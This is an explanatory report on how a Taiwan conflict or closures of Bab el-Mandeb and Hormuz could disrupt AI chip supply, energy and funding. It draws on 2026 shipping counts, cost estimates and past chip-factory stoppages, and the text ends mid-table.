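# A Taiwan conflict or Red Sea closure as a threat to AI chip supply and the US economy

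## How AI chips are made and how they depend on two sea passages

AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the silicon wafers for nearly all of the advanced ones. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and which imports about 96% of its energy. A conflict over Taiwan or a closure of Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, could reduce the supply of chips, or of the energy and money that AI also needs. The Taiwan conflict has not happened, but Bab el-Mandeb was partly closed in 2026, the same year that war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz.

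A conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the chip factories themselves. Hardly any AI chips travel through Bab el-Mandeb and the Red Sea, but oil, containers and heavy equipment do, so a closure there would affect AI indirectly, through higher prices and delays.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers of AI accelerators, and none of them owns a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For almost every leading AI design, that foundry is TSMC. *The Global Microchip Conflict* (Harit and Budania, 2026) attributes this split between design and manufacturing to cost, since a leading-edge chip costs roughly $500–600 million to design, while the factory that makes it can cost more than $15 billion.

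The factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a round silicon wafer, which is then cut into dozens of dies, each a bare processor. Engineers name each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The OECD's *The chip landscape* notes that marketing heavily influences the labels below about 14 nm. Leading-edge chips are those made with the newest generations. Current accelerators use the 3 to 5 nm generations, which are also used for phone and server processors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC makes the dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

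The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close beside the processor to supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea. It is then shipped to be packaged with the processor, which for most accelerators happens in Taiwan. If Taiwan were closed off, the Korean memory meant for those accelerators could not be packaged there either.

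Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one accelerator. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and this step happens about eight weeks before shipment. Other companies, such as Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor, also package and test AI chips. TSMC now makes some leading-edge wafers in Arizona, but in early 2026 those still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

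Epoch AI estimates that the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic production. It used die sizes and factory yields to convert the designers' chip sales into wafers, memory and packaging, then divided by the world's supply of each. The designers report revenue, so Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips, but the gap is too wide for errors of a few percentage points to matter much. If Taiwan lost part of its wafer capacity, AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers for what remained. They could not do the same for packaging or memory because they already buy nearly all of the supply.

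That slack in wafers may be shrinking. TSMC could package an estimated 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, puts TSMC's new target at 125,000 a month. More packaging increases demand for dies. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

Manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards and fit the boards into server racks with ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese companies are heavily involved in this step too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform depends on 150 supply partners in Taiwan, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. AMD's rival Helios system relies on the Taiwanese server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, along with two Taiwanese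 packaging firms. It's harder to say what share of assembly happens in Taiwan, because several of these companies also run plants in Mexico and the United States. Assembly is probably the easiest step to move.

Finished chips travel mostly by air because they are light and very valuable, and a customer who has paid for a data centre does not want to wait a month for them to arrive by sea. The data centre also needs transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling plant. This equipment goes by ship because it is heavy, and a large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes. A Red Sea closure can therefore delay a data centre even if its chips arrive on time.

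### What Taiwan's share is a share of

Taiwan makes 90% of the world's leading-edge chips but a far smaller share of all chips. People often mistakenly apply the 90% figure to all chips.

The OECD counted the world's wafer capacity as of September 2025, in wafers per month at a standard size. China leads in older logic chips, with 4.23 million wafers against Taiwan's 2.48 million. South Korea leads in ordinary memory, with 4.58 million. Taiwan leads in what the OECD calls advanced logic, with 1.55 million against 0.84 million for the United States. Taiwan's lead looks modest because this category covers everything below 20 nm, including processes that are many years old.

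Foundry figures also cause confusion because they leave out chips that companies such as Intel both design and make. TSMC has no close rival in the foundry business, with sales of $122.5 billion in 2025, nearly ten times those of Samsung's foundry arm, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, gives a figure that includes the island's other foundries. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and the book argues for Taiwan's importance, but its figure is consistent with the others. IDC's wider category, "Foundry 2.0", includes companies that make their own non-memory chips, and Zeng expects TSMC to have only 44% of that market in 2026.

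Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which the Taipei Times summarised, contains the most direct statement about AI accelerators. The one visible exception to that statement is Huawei, which supplies a small part of the world's AI computing power from China.

| What is counted | Whose share | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip industry, from design to testing | Taiwan | about 18% | Harit and Budania |
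| Foundry revenue, 2025 | TSMC | 69.9% | Focus Taiwan |
| Foundry market, 2026 edition | Taiwan | over 78% | Tung |
| Leading-edge production, 2025 | TSMC | about 90% | Epoch AI |
| Cutting-edge AI accelerators | TSMC | nearly all | Taipei Times |

TSMC's share also differs from Taiwan's because the company has fabs abroad. The difference is still small for AI chips, but it will grow. SemiMedia reported that the research firm TrendForce, using a broader definition of "advanced", expects Taiwan to hold about 55% of advanced output by 2030.

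### The fuel behind the fabs

Taiwan has almost no fuel of its own. Imports met over 94% of its energy demand in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026). Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) gives a figure of about 96%. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Nuclear power had supplied nearly half of the little energy the island produced in 2024.

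Natural gas generated 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, coal 35%, renewables 13% and nuclear 1%, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Taiwan aims to raise the share from gas to 50% and from renewables to 20%, and cut coal to 27%, by the end of 2026, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*.

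Taiwan can store less gas than any other fuel. Producers chill the gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) so that ships can carry it. LNG tanks are expensive, and some of the LNG keeps evaporating from them, as S&P Global explained in 2024. CSIS puts the stock at 12 days of LNG, 40 days of coal and 140 days of crude oil. Other counts differ by only a few days. The legal minimum for gas rises from 11 days to 14 in 2027.

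These day counts assume normal consumption, which would not continue in a crisis. Coal plants could also replace some gas-fired generation. CSIS reports that the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese public think tank, estimates that all stockpiles and renewables together could sustain the island for more than 40 days without imports. The share of that power going to fabs would be a political decision, which no government has yet had to make.

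TSMC uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, according to CSIS. Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that the share was about 10%, as the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *台積最新資料曝光 這數字太驚人！* (2026). The whole chip industry uses 17.7% of the island's electricity in 2026, and the state electricity company, Taipower, expects that to reach 24.3% by 2030, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台當局估2030年半導體產業用電佔比近25%* (2026). In principle, a government that put fabs first might keep them running for some time, because Taiwan's renewables generate more electricity than TSMC uses. But fabs need steady power at all hours, which sun and wind don't provide, and TSMC's suppliers need power too.

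The ports are another weakness because all of Taiwan's LNG arrives through three terminals on the west coast, facing China. The largest, Yung-An, has more than half of their combined capacity. Imports in 2025 exceeded 1.1 trillion cubic feet, more than the EIA's figure for the terminals' annual capacity. An expansion due in 2026 would add about a fifth to that capacity, but the other two terminals still could not take Yung-An's ships if it closed.

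Taiwan's fuels also come from different places. In 2025, Australia supplied 34% of its LNG, Qatar 33% and the United States 10%. Most of its crude oil came from the Persian Gulf, and 27% came from the United States. Australia and Indonesia together supplied 79% of its coal. A shock in the Middle East would therefore affect Taiwan's gas and oil supplies but not its coal, while a blockade of the island would stop imports of all three.

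### The straits

The Taiwan Strait lies between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland and is about 130 kilometres across at its narrowest. Harit and Budania cite an estimate that $2.45 trillion of goods passed through it in 2022. About $1.3 trillion a year is China's own trade, more than any other economy's, so closing the strait would badly hurt China too. Ships passing through could instead go around the eastern side of the island, but ships bound for Taiwan's western ports could not avoid the strait.

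Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, so Qatar's LNG has to pass through it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Another Hormuz?*, almost 21 million barrels of oil a day went through Hormuz in the first half of 2025, compared with 4.2 million through Bab el-Mandeb.

The Bab el-Mandeb strait is about 20 miles wide and joins the Red Sea to the Indian Ocean, with Yemen on its eastern shore. The Suez Canal is at the other end of the Red Sea, so the short sea route between Asia and Europe runs through both. About 12 to 15% of the world's seaborne trade uses the Red Sea, including 30% of container traffic. Ships can avoid the strait by sailing around Africa, so closing it makes voyages longer and more expensive but does not trap cargo as closing Hormuz does.

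Gulf oil bound for Taiwan normally goes east from Hormuz without entering the Red Sea. A pipeline also carries oil across Saudi Arabia to ports on the Red Sea, and the Saudis export 4 to 5 million barrels a day this way. With Hormuz shut, this is the main detour, and tankers that load at those ports for Asia have to pass through Bab el-Mandeb. CSIS reports that many Taiwanese energy companies switched to Red Sea and other routes in 2026. If both straits closed, tankers from the Saudi ports could still go north through Suez and around Africa, a much longer trip.

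Qatar's gas has no comparable detour around Hormuz. Oil generates only about 1% of Taiwan's electricity, so a Hormuz closure can deprive Taiwan's power stations of fuel, while a Red Sea closure by itself mainly makes fuel more expensive.

The Houthis are an armed movement that controls the Yemeni capital, Sanaa, and much of the country's Red Sea coast. Iran gives them weapons, training and intelligence, though the Council on Foreign Relations describes them as an independent partner. They began attacking ships in late 2023 to protest Israel's campaign in Gaza, and paused after the 2025 ceasefire there. In July 2026 they declared a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia. Yemen's internationally recognised government, with Saudi support, is fighting them for the coast around the strait.

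### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

A conflict over Taiwan could take several forms, and they would do very different things to chip supply.

In a quarantine, China's coast guard or customs service takes control of shipping to Taiwan, for example by ordering vessels to stop at a Chinese port for inspection. Beijing would present this as law enforcement, without declaring war. China could let cargo flights and fuel through, or it could hold back a few LNG tankers to put pressure on Taiwan. A few might be enough, because Taiwan has 12 days of gas in storage.

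A blockade is a military operation that closes Taiwan's ports and airspace to traffic. The airspace matters as much as the sea because finished chips leave by plane. A blockade would stop exports of accelerators at once, even while the fabs still had power to make them.

In an invasion, Chinese forces land and try to take the island. Only an invasion requires ground fighting around the fabs, but Stratechery points out that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's plants without a landing, and CSIS lists cyberattacks and strikes on the power grid among Beijing's options. The supply of AI chips would take longer to recover from the loss of fabs than from a quarantine, because ships can return within weeks of a quarantine's end, whereas a new fab takes two to three years to build.

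### Stock and flow

AI compute is the total processing capacity of AI chips, often counted in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022. The stock of compute is the capacity already installed in data centres, and the flow is the capacity that new chips add. A Taiwan conflict would disrupt the flow but not the stock, most of which is far from Taiwan.

The AI Index puts the stock of AI chips at about 17 million H100 equivalents. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that new chips add 2 million a month and no old chips wear out. Without any shock (the baseline), the stock reaches 41 million after a year. If a blockade stops every shipment on the first day, users see no change the next morning, because all 17 million are still running. After a year the stock is still 17 million, about 41% of the baseline.

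The effect on supply also depends on which step stops. If only the wafer fabs stopped, while packaging and transport continued, the dies already in the pipeline would supply new accelerators for about 16 weeks. In this example, that would add about 7 million accelerators, for a stock of about 24 million at the end of the year. A blockade would cut off this supply too, because the half-finished chips would be stuck on the island.

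### Three routes from a shock to AI

The first risk is a chip shortage, and a Taiwan conflict is the obvious possible cause. The damage would start small and grow each month, as in the example above. Companies that had planned to train larger models on next year's chips would notice the shortage well before their users did.

Energy is the second route, since fuel can become more expensive or fail to arrive. Taiwan faced higher costs in 2026, when Taipower expected its fuel bill for the year to rise by over NT$120 billion, about $3.8 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). Taiwan also came close to a shortage that March, when Qatar told customers that it could not meet its contracts. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwan found replacements for 22 Qatari cargoes due in March and April. Those ships could still reach Taiwan,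 but a blockade would stop them. Storing gas abroad would not solve this problem. An official of Taiwan's Energy Administration told the Taipei Times (2026) that any strategic reserve must be able to reach the island even during hostilities with China.

Chipmakers can tolerate higher energy prices, but an energy shortage would stop production. A fab whose products sell for tens of thousands of dollars each can pay much more for electricity before it makes sense to shut down. Data centres in other countries can also tolerate higher prices, up to a point.

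The third route is through funding. AI depends on private investment, which the AI Index put at $285.9 billion in the United States alone in 2025, and on the profits and borrowing of a few technology companies. A shock that caused a recession or raised interest rates could shrink those budgets even if every fab and ship kept running. A long closure of the Red Sea and Hormuz could have this effect without any Chinese involvement.

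This last route takes years to affect supply. TSMC's spending on new plant and equipment fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, and Stratechery blames that restraint for the chip shortage of 2026. TSMC planned to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about the sum, and expected it to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. If a shock had frightened the company out of spending it, most of the lost production would have been in 2028 and 2029.

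## What shipping records show about the Red Sea and Hormuz

Many shipowners have routed their vessels away from Bab el-Mandeb since the end of 2023, but others have kept sailing through it, so the Red Sea "closure" has so far been only partial. Even at the height of the first Houthi campaign, traffic fell by about 60%, according to the *Red Sea Brief* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence. Hormuz came much closer to fully closing in 2026.

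### From the first attacks to the Iran war

In November 2023 the Houthis seized a car carrier, the *Galaxy Leader*. Most shipowners kept using the Bab el-Mandeb strait at first. They switched in large numbers to the route around the Cape of Good Hope only when the attacks began to look indiscriminate. Oil shipments through the strait fell from 9.3 million barrels a day in 2023 to 4.1 million in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

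The United States organised a multinational naval force to protect shipping and, in March 2025, stepped up its strikes on Houthi bases. A US-Houthi ceasefire ended that campaign in May, but it did not cover Israeli-linked ships and collapsed after two months. Container lines rebuilt their timetables around the Cape. Invezz (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 the new timetables were stable and ships were arriving more reliably. The lines did not want to return to the Red Sea until they were confident they would not soon have to leave again.

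A ceasefire in Gaza in October 2025 encouraged some shipping lines to try returning to the Red Sea. Transits of the Bab el Mandeb strait reached 1,128 that November, the most since January 2024 but still less than half the level before the Houthis seized the *Galaxy Leader*, according to Lloyd's List's *Bab el Mandeb transits hit highest level in nearly two years*. The Danish line Maersk sent test voyages through, and in February 2026 it announced the first Red Sea services of Gemini, its alliance with the German line Hapag-Lloyd. The return was short-lived, according to The Maritime Executive, because war with Iran broke out at the end of that month.

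### Hormuz closes and Saudi oil moves west

Attacks on ships began at once. Between 28 February and 8 March, UK Maritime Trade Operations, a reporting centre, logged 13 incidents in the Persian Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf of Oman. gCaptain reported that ten were attacks. Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd and the French line CMA CGM resumed sending ships around the Cape in March, although the Houthis did not join the war until 28 March and then fired at Israel, not at shipping.

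A two-week ceasefire between Iran and the United States led to talks in Islamabad. After those talks failed, the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. In April the Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational naval centre that advises merchant ships, told operators to treat the usual lanes through Hormuz as a possible minefield, but rated the threat at Bab el-Mandeb only moderate (JMIC, 2026). Traffic through Hormuz had tentatively begun to recover by June, but the UN's shipping agency paused its evacuation of stranded vessels after another attack, according to Skuld's *Maritime security update* (2026). Another ceasefire collapsed in July, and Al-Monitor (2026) described traffic through Hormuz as near a standstill again.

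With Hormuz shut, Saudi Arabia ran its pipeline to the Red Sea at its full capacity of 7 million barrels a day, according to ORF Middle East, a research institute. Not all of that oil was for export. Lloyd's List Intelligence estimates that exports from Yanbu, the port at the end of the pipeline, rose from about 0.76 million barrels a day to 3.8 million. S&P Global puts them at 3.9 million for the second quarter but calls that "more than double" the previous year's level, so the two firms evidently used different baselines. About 80% of Yanbu's crude went to buyers east of Suez, which left the Saudis dependent on the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea.

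Container lines were also coming back. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced in early July that their Gemini network would gradually return to the Red Sea. In the week ending 19 July, Bab el-Mandeb had more transits than in any week since December 2023.

### The ban on Saudi-linked ships

On 20 July the Houthis banned ships from calling at Saudi ports. Any vessel that did so could become a target, regardless of flag or owner. PBS reported that a Houthi media official said the strait would close. The Houthis soon narrowed the threat to Saudi-linked shipping.

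Oil tankers reacted first. At least three very large crude carriers, which hold about two million barrels each, had turned back or stopped by the next morning. One Chinese carrier turned back, then went through after the Houthis granted it safe passage. Weathernews, a weather and shipping-data company, counted an average of 23 tankers a day at or near Yanbu in the first 19 days of July, 7 on 24 July and close to zero on the 25th. Much of that last drop was probably due to crews switching off their tracking signals, but oil volumes also fell by about 40%, from 5.16 to 3.09 million barrels a day, according to the data firm Vortexa.

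Container lines mostly kept using the strait after the ban, and eighteen of them sent ships through in the following week. In August Maersk continued to restore services between Asia and Europe via Suez, and MSC said it would resume a limited number of sailings, Lloyd's List Intelligence reported. That same month, an attack on a ship in the Red Sea killed six people. The lines seem to have believed what the Houthis said about targets, although no group claimed that attack.

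The fighting then moved ashore, and the Houthis captured the port of Mokha and several islands near the strait on 10 and 11 September. In early October Yemen's government launched an offensive with Saudi air support and soon said it had retaken the strait, including Perim, the island in its middle. Houthi media denied that the group had lost Perim. *Bab el-Mandeb* (2026), from the energy-route tracking site Strategic Energy Map, found no independent confirmation of either account. Also in October, a Houthi missile strike on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people.

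By November, conditions in the two straits were quite different. JMIC reported no confirmed attack on a merchant ship in the southern Red Sea between 5 and 11 November, and described Bab el-Mandeb as open but volatile. In the second half of that week, projectiles hit four tankers in and near Hormuz. Later that month, the US Navy widened its blockade to cover ships that load Iranian cargo at sea, according to The Maritime Executive.

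Neither conflict had ended by early December. On 7 December Al-Manar (2026), the television channel of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, reported a Saudi air strike in Yemen. It also quoted Iran's foreign minister on what it would take to end the war with the United States.

### Why the counts of ships disagree

Most counts start from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which uses transponders to broadcast each ship's identity and position. A tracking firm draws a line across the strait and records a transit each time a signal crosses it. Weathernews used latitude 12.58° north. The count leaves out ships that approach the line and turn back, and ships that "go dark" by switching off their transponders. Analysts can sometimes add dark ships later, when their signals return on the far side, so the newest figures are usually too low.

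Weathernews found an average of 42.5 transits a day from 1 to 19 July and 32.1 from 20 to 28 July, a fall of 24%. Transits by tankers fell by 31%, and transits by bulk carriers, which move cargoes such as grain and ore, fell by 29%. Container ship transits fell by only 4%, from 8.4 a day to 8.0.

*Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo* (Rahman, 2026) reports a much larger fall, of 56%. The figure covers commodity vessels, so it leaves out the container ships, which had barely changed course. The article also reports that 15 commodity vessels crossed on Sunday 26 July. If the 56% refers to that Sunday, the starting point was about 34 a day. *Red Sea shipping slows after Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia, data shows* (Tan, 2026) gives only 11 for the same day, using data from the tracking firm Kpler. *Ships transiting via Bab el-Mandeb strait at highest in a week* (Ammon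 News, 2026) reports that Kpler's preliminary count two days later was 39, the highest since the day before the ban. Because Kpler's count more than tripled in two days, a single day's count is a poor guide to how far traffic fell.

Other July figures are close to the lower estimate. S&P Global counted 32 crossings on 27 July, about three quarters of the average for June and early July, according to ANI's *Stable Vessel Traffic at Hormuz and Bab el-Mandeb Straits* (2026). Lloyd's List Intelligence, which counts cargo ships able to carry more than 10,000 tonnes, found that visible transits fell 28% between the week before the ban and the week after it, or 26% including the dark transits it knew of.

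The baseline also matters, because the week before the ban was unusually busy. Lloyd's List Intelligence compared the first three weeks of the ban with the previous six months and found that average weekly traffic had fallen about 10%, from 296 transits to 265. The ban cut traffic by roughly a quarter at first and by much less over the following weeks.

The autumn figures are easier to misread because they pair a three-day total with a daily baseline. Strategic Energy Map reported that JMIC had recorded 58 transits over 22 to 24 October, "against a baseline near 61/day". That is an average of about 19 a day, or 68% below the baseline. The baseline dates from 2023, before the Houthi campaign, so much of the drop happened long before July 2026.

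JMIC's later counts rose and then fell. It counted an average of about 35 transits a day in the week before 5 November, 28 a day from 5 to 7 November, and 23 a day from 8 to 11 November, or 92 over those last four days. These counts cover cargo ships able to carry more than 1,000 tonnes and leave out fishing boats, tugs and yachts.

Al-Manar relayed a figure from the Houthi-run transport ministry in Sanaa of 1,100 international commercial ships for all of November, or about 37 a day. JMIC's figures for 5 to 11 November add up to about 176 ships, so the other 23 days would have needed about 40 a day to reach the ministry's total. Traffic could have recovered later in the month. The ministry may also have included smaller ships, or ships that crossed with AIS switched off, which are visible from the coast but not to satellites tracking AIS.

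The Houthis also have an interest in reporting a high number, since they say everyone except the Saudis can pass safely. Their figure is close to the 1,128 that Lloyd's List gave for November 2025, when the attacks had paused. The Houthi figure is a plausible upper estimate, but it isn't enough to show that traffic recovered without support from a tracking firm.

| Source | Ships counted | Period in 2026 | Transits per day | Compared with | Fall |
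|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weathernews | All types, transponders on | 20–28 July | 32 | 42.5, 1–19 July | 24% |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | Over 10,000 tonnes, with known dark ships | 20–26 July | 38 | 51, the week before | 26% |
| Rahman | Commodity vessels | 26 July | 15 | about 34 (implied) | 56% |
| Strategic Energy Map, from JMIC | Cargo ships over 1,000 tonnes | 22–24 October | 19 | 61, in 2023 | 68% |
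| JMIC | Cargo ships over 1,000 tonnes | 8–11 November | 23 | 61, in 2023 | 62% |
| Al-Manar, from the Sanaa ministry | "Commercial" ships | November | 37 | none given | none given |

Ships are even harder to count at Hormuz. JMIC reported that in late September ship trackers saw fewer than ten vessels a day there, while US Navy data showed about 30. The navy counts only the ships it helps through, many of which probably turn off their tracking signals for the crossing. In the second week of November it helped about 34 a day. Even adding the ten or so a day that trackers saw crossing without its help, traffic was about a third of the prewar level of about 138 vessels a day.

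Ship counts are also an imperfect measure of cargo. By late October, Middle Eastern oil exports were approaching their pre-war level, mostly by routes that avoid Hormuz, even though few ships were passing through the strait.

### What the detour costs

Sailing around the Cape adds about 12 days to a voyage, according to Strategic Energy Map. ORF Middle East gives a range of 10 to 14 days and puts the cost of extra fuel at $1.2 million to $1.8 million per round trip. For a large container ship carrying 10,000 containers, that comes to $120 to $180 per container.

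The detour also ties up ships. Morningstar's *Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd Begin Return to the Red Sea* estimates that the extra sailing time removes 15 to 20% of effective capacity on routes that would otherwise use Suez. Those routes carry about 30% of the world's container trade, so the worldwide loss is 4.5 to 6%. This lets lines charge more. Investors appear to expect prices to fall when ships return to the short route, since Maersk's shares fell 5.5% and Hapag-Lloyd's 2.5% on 6 July, after the two lines announced their return.

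Container lines had spare ships. Before the war, an analyst quoted by gCaptain expected container rates to fall by as much as 25% worldwide in 2026, even if nothing changed in the Red Sea. The detour would have absorbed some of the spare ships. Tankers had no such surplus, and S&P Global reported that the Houthi ban drove up their rates as Saudi crude took longer routes. In mid-August, Lloyd's List Intelligence described those rates as exceptionally strong. A fully loaded supertanker sits too deep in the water for the Suez Canal, so to go north from Yanbu it has to unload part of its oil into an Egyptian pipeline and reload it in the Mediterranean before starting the trip around Africa.

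An owner who keeps to the short route pays for war-risk insurance, which covers damage from hostilities that ordinary policies exclude. ORF Middle East reported in spring 2026 that premiums had risen by more than 1,000% since the war began. The added cost depends on the starting rate. If a premium of 0.05% of a ship's value rose elevenfold, to 0.55%, the owner of a $100 million ship would pay $550,000 per passage, or $1.1 million for a round trip. That is slightly less than the cost of the extra fuel for going around the Cape. With the two costs so close, it is not surprising that some owners diverted and others didn't.

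Insurers reacted more calmly to the July ban. Reinsurers withdrew their support for some war-risk cover, but the mutual associations that insure most of the world's fleet quickly arranged a replacement. Lloyd's List Intelligence says this helped avoid the jumps in premiums seen in earlier crises. Saudi-owned and Saudi-flagged ships appear to have been excluded.

### What reached AI

Little of the equipment that AI depends on needs to travel through the Red Sea. Finished accelerators and the most delicate chipmaking tools, such as the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML sends to Taiwan, travel by air. Sturdier factory equipment from Europe can go by sea, and the shorter route to Taiwan and South Korea runs through Suez and Bab el-Mandeb.

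Whether transformers, generators, switchgear and cooling plant pass through the Red Sea depends on where the factory and the data centre are. A South Korean transformer bound for Texas crosses the Pacific, while a German one bound for Virginia crosses the Atlantic. The routes exposed to disruption are mainly those from Asia to Europe and from Europe to Asia or the Gulf, along with some from southern Asia to the American east coast. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, so most of their heavy equipment probably doesn't pass through the Red Sea.

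The share of data-centre equipment that passes through the Red Sea is hard to estimate because the equipment is spread across many customs categories. The Council on Foreign Relations lists electronics among the Red Sea's main cargoes, and ORF Middle East estimates that 40% of world trade in vacuum cleaners and 25% of world trade in microwaves pass through Bab el-Mandeb, but neither gives a figure for data-centre equipment.

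None of these shipping sources reports a data centre or chip factory that had to wait for equipment because of either strait. This is weak evidence that nothing was late, because trackers count ships rather than the contents of containers, and a company whose transformer arrives two weeks late has little reason to announce it. The container lines' behaviour is better evidence, because they barely reduced their traffic in July and added services in August.

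Most large container lines were already sailing around Africa in 2024 and 2025, and AI construction still grew rapidly. Companies therefore had two years to build the extra travel days into their schedules before the events of 2026. A new closure of the Red Sea would mostly undo a recovery in container shipping that had only begun.

Data centres in the Gulf are more exposed, mainly because of Hormuz. Jebel Ali, the largest container port in the United Arab Emirates, lies inside the strait. Ships can unload at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan on the outer coast instead, and trucks can carry the cargo across, but about 165 vessels were crowded around those two ports on 12 November. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the region's overland routes as highly costly. Qatar's helium, which chip factories use and cannot easily replace, also leaves through Hormuz.

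The Red Sea also matters to AI because of its undersea cables, which ship counts don't cover. About 90% of the fibre-optic cables between Europe and Asia run through it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and earlier damage to them disrupted cloud services in several regions. A broken cable could slow an AI service for users on the far side of it, but it would not stop data centres from running or delay chip deliveries to new ones.

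When equipment takes the long route, the cost of the delay depends on what is held up until it arrives. If a $3.5 million server rack arrives 12 days late and the buyer has borrowed the money at 8% a year, the interest for those days is $3.5 million × 0.08 × 12/365, or about $9,000, which is 0.3% of the price. The buyer also loses 12 days of use, worth roughly another $23,000 if the rack has a useful life of five years. The total is still under 1% of the price.

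Suppose the racks arrive on time but a $3 million transformer arrives 12 days late. The site's 1,000 racks, worth $3.5 billion, can't run without it. Interest on the racks over those 12 days comes to about $9.2 million, three times the price of the transformer, and the lost use adds about $23 million.

Most of this cost comes from delays that builders don't expect. A builder who knows the voyage will take 12 days longer can order the transformer 12 days earlier, if the factory has a slot, and pay about $8,000 in extra interest. It is too late to do this if the transformer is already at sea when the attacks start and the ship turns around.

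## What happened when chip factories lost power, gases or equipment

A power cut of a few minutes can wipe out weeks of output at a chip factory, whereas a transformer that arrives 12 days late delays a data centre by about 12 days. Earthquakes, storms and fires have stopped enough chip factories to show roughly how long recovery takes. In 2026, the war with Iran caused a longer disruption when it cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use every day.

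### Stopping and restarting a fab

A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three to four months in the fab. Machines coat it with a thin layer of material, print a pattern on the layer with light, etch away part of it, and repeat the cycle dozens of times. A large fab therefore holds many unfinished wafers at any moment.

Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers a day and each takes 100 days to finish, so 100,000 are always in process. If a power cut ruins a tenth of them, the fab loses 10,000 wafers, or ten days of output, even if every machine restarts within an hour. If the cut ruins all of them, the fab finishes no wafers until 100 days after the restart.

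When a fab loses power, the wafers inside machines are damaged first. Those in a furnace or an etching chamber get the wrong amount of heat or gas, and engineers usually have to scrap them. Wafers waiting between steps can last longer, but some freshly etched surfaces react with the air within hours. The fans that keep dust out of the clean room also slow down or stop, and particles settle on wafers and machines. Batteries and diesel generators can keep safety systems and some fans running, but a large fab uses too much electricity for them to sustain production.

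Staff have to restart a factory in a set order. They first restore clean air, cooling, purified water and gases. Pumps then empty the vacuum chambers, and furnaces and lasers return to stable temperatures. Engineers run test wafers through each machine and measure the results before using it for production. Lithography machines, which print the patterns, need particular care because they must place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below. Restarting is faster after a planned shutdown, when staff have had time to empty the machines.

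### Stoppages from 1999 to 2025

In June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi in Japan, where Western Digital and the company now called Kioxia ran a huge flash-memory complex. Western Digital did not expect normal production until mid-July.

In February 2021, a winter storm left Texas short of electricity, and the local utility in Austin told its largest industrial customers to shut down. Samsung therefore had some notice before its Austin fab lost power. The outage lasted only a few days, but the fab took until about the end of March to get back to normal. NXP, a Dutch maker of car chips with two plants in the city, lost about a month of production.

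In March 2021 a plating machine caught fire at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company that supplies many of the world's car chips. The fire burned only about 600 square metres, but soot spread through the clean room and 23 machines needed repair or replacement. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent people to help, and at the peak about 1,600 workers a day were on the site. Production restarted 29 days after the fire and was back to its earlier level by day 97.

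Earthquakes have been the main disruption to Taiwan's fabs. In September 1999, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake cut power for about four days to the science park in Hsinchu, where most of the island's fabs then stood. It also broke quartz tubes inside the furnaces, and suppliers abroad sent new ones. Most fabs were near full production again within about two weeks. That recovery time is probably a poor guide for a modern fab, because chips took far fewer steps to make in 1999 and the machines tolerated larger errors.

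When an earthquake of similar strength struck the east coast in April 2024, TSMC's fabs kept their power. The company had more than 70% of its machines running within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. A much weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more, because it struck closer to the fabs in Tainan.

| Stoppage | Cause | Time to normal or near-normal production | Loss reported by the company |
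|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu, 1999 | Earthquake, about four days without power | about 2 weeks | varied by company |
| Yokkaichi, 2019 | 13-minute power cut | about 1 month | about 6 million terabytes of memory (Western Digital's share) |
| Samsung Austin, 2021 | Storm, power off for days | about 6 weeks | 71,000 wafers affected, 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) |
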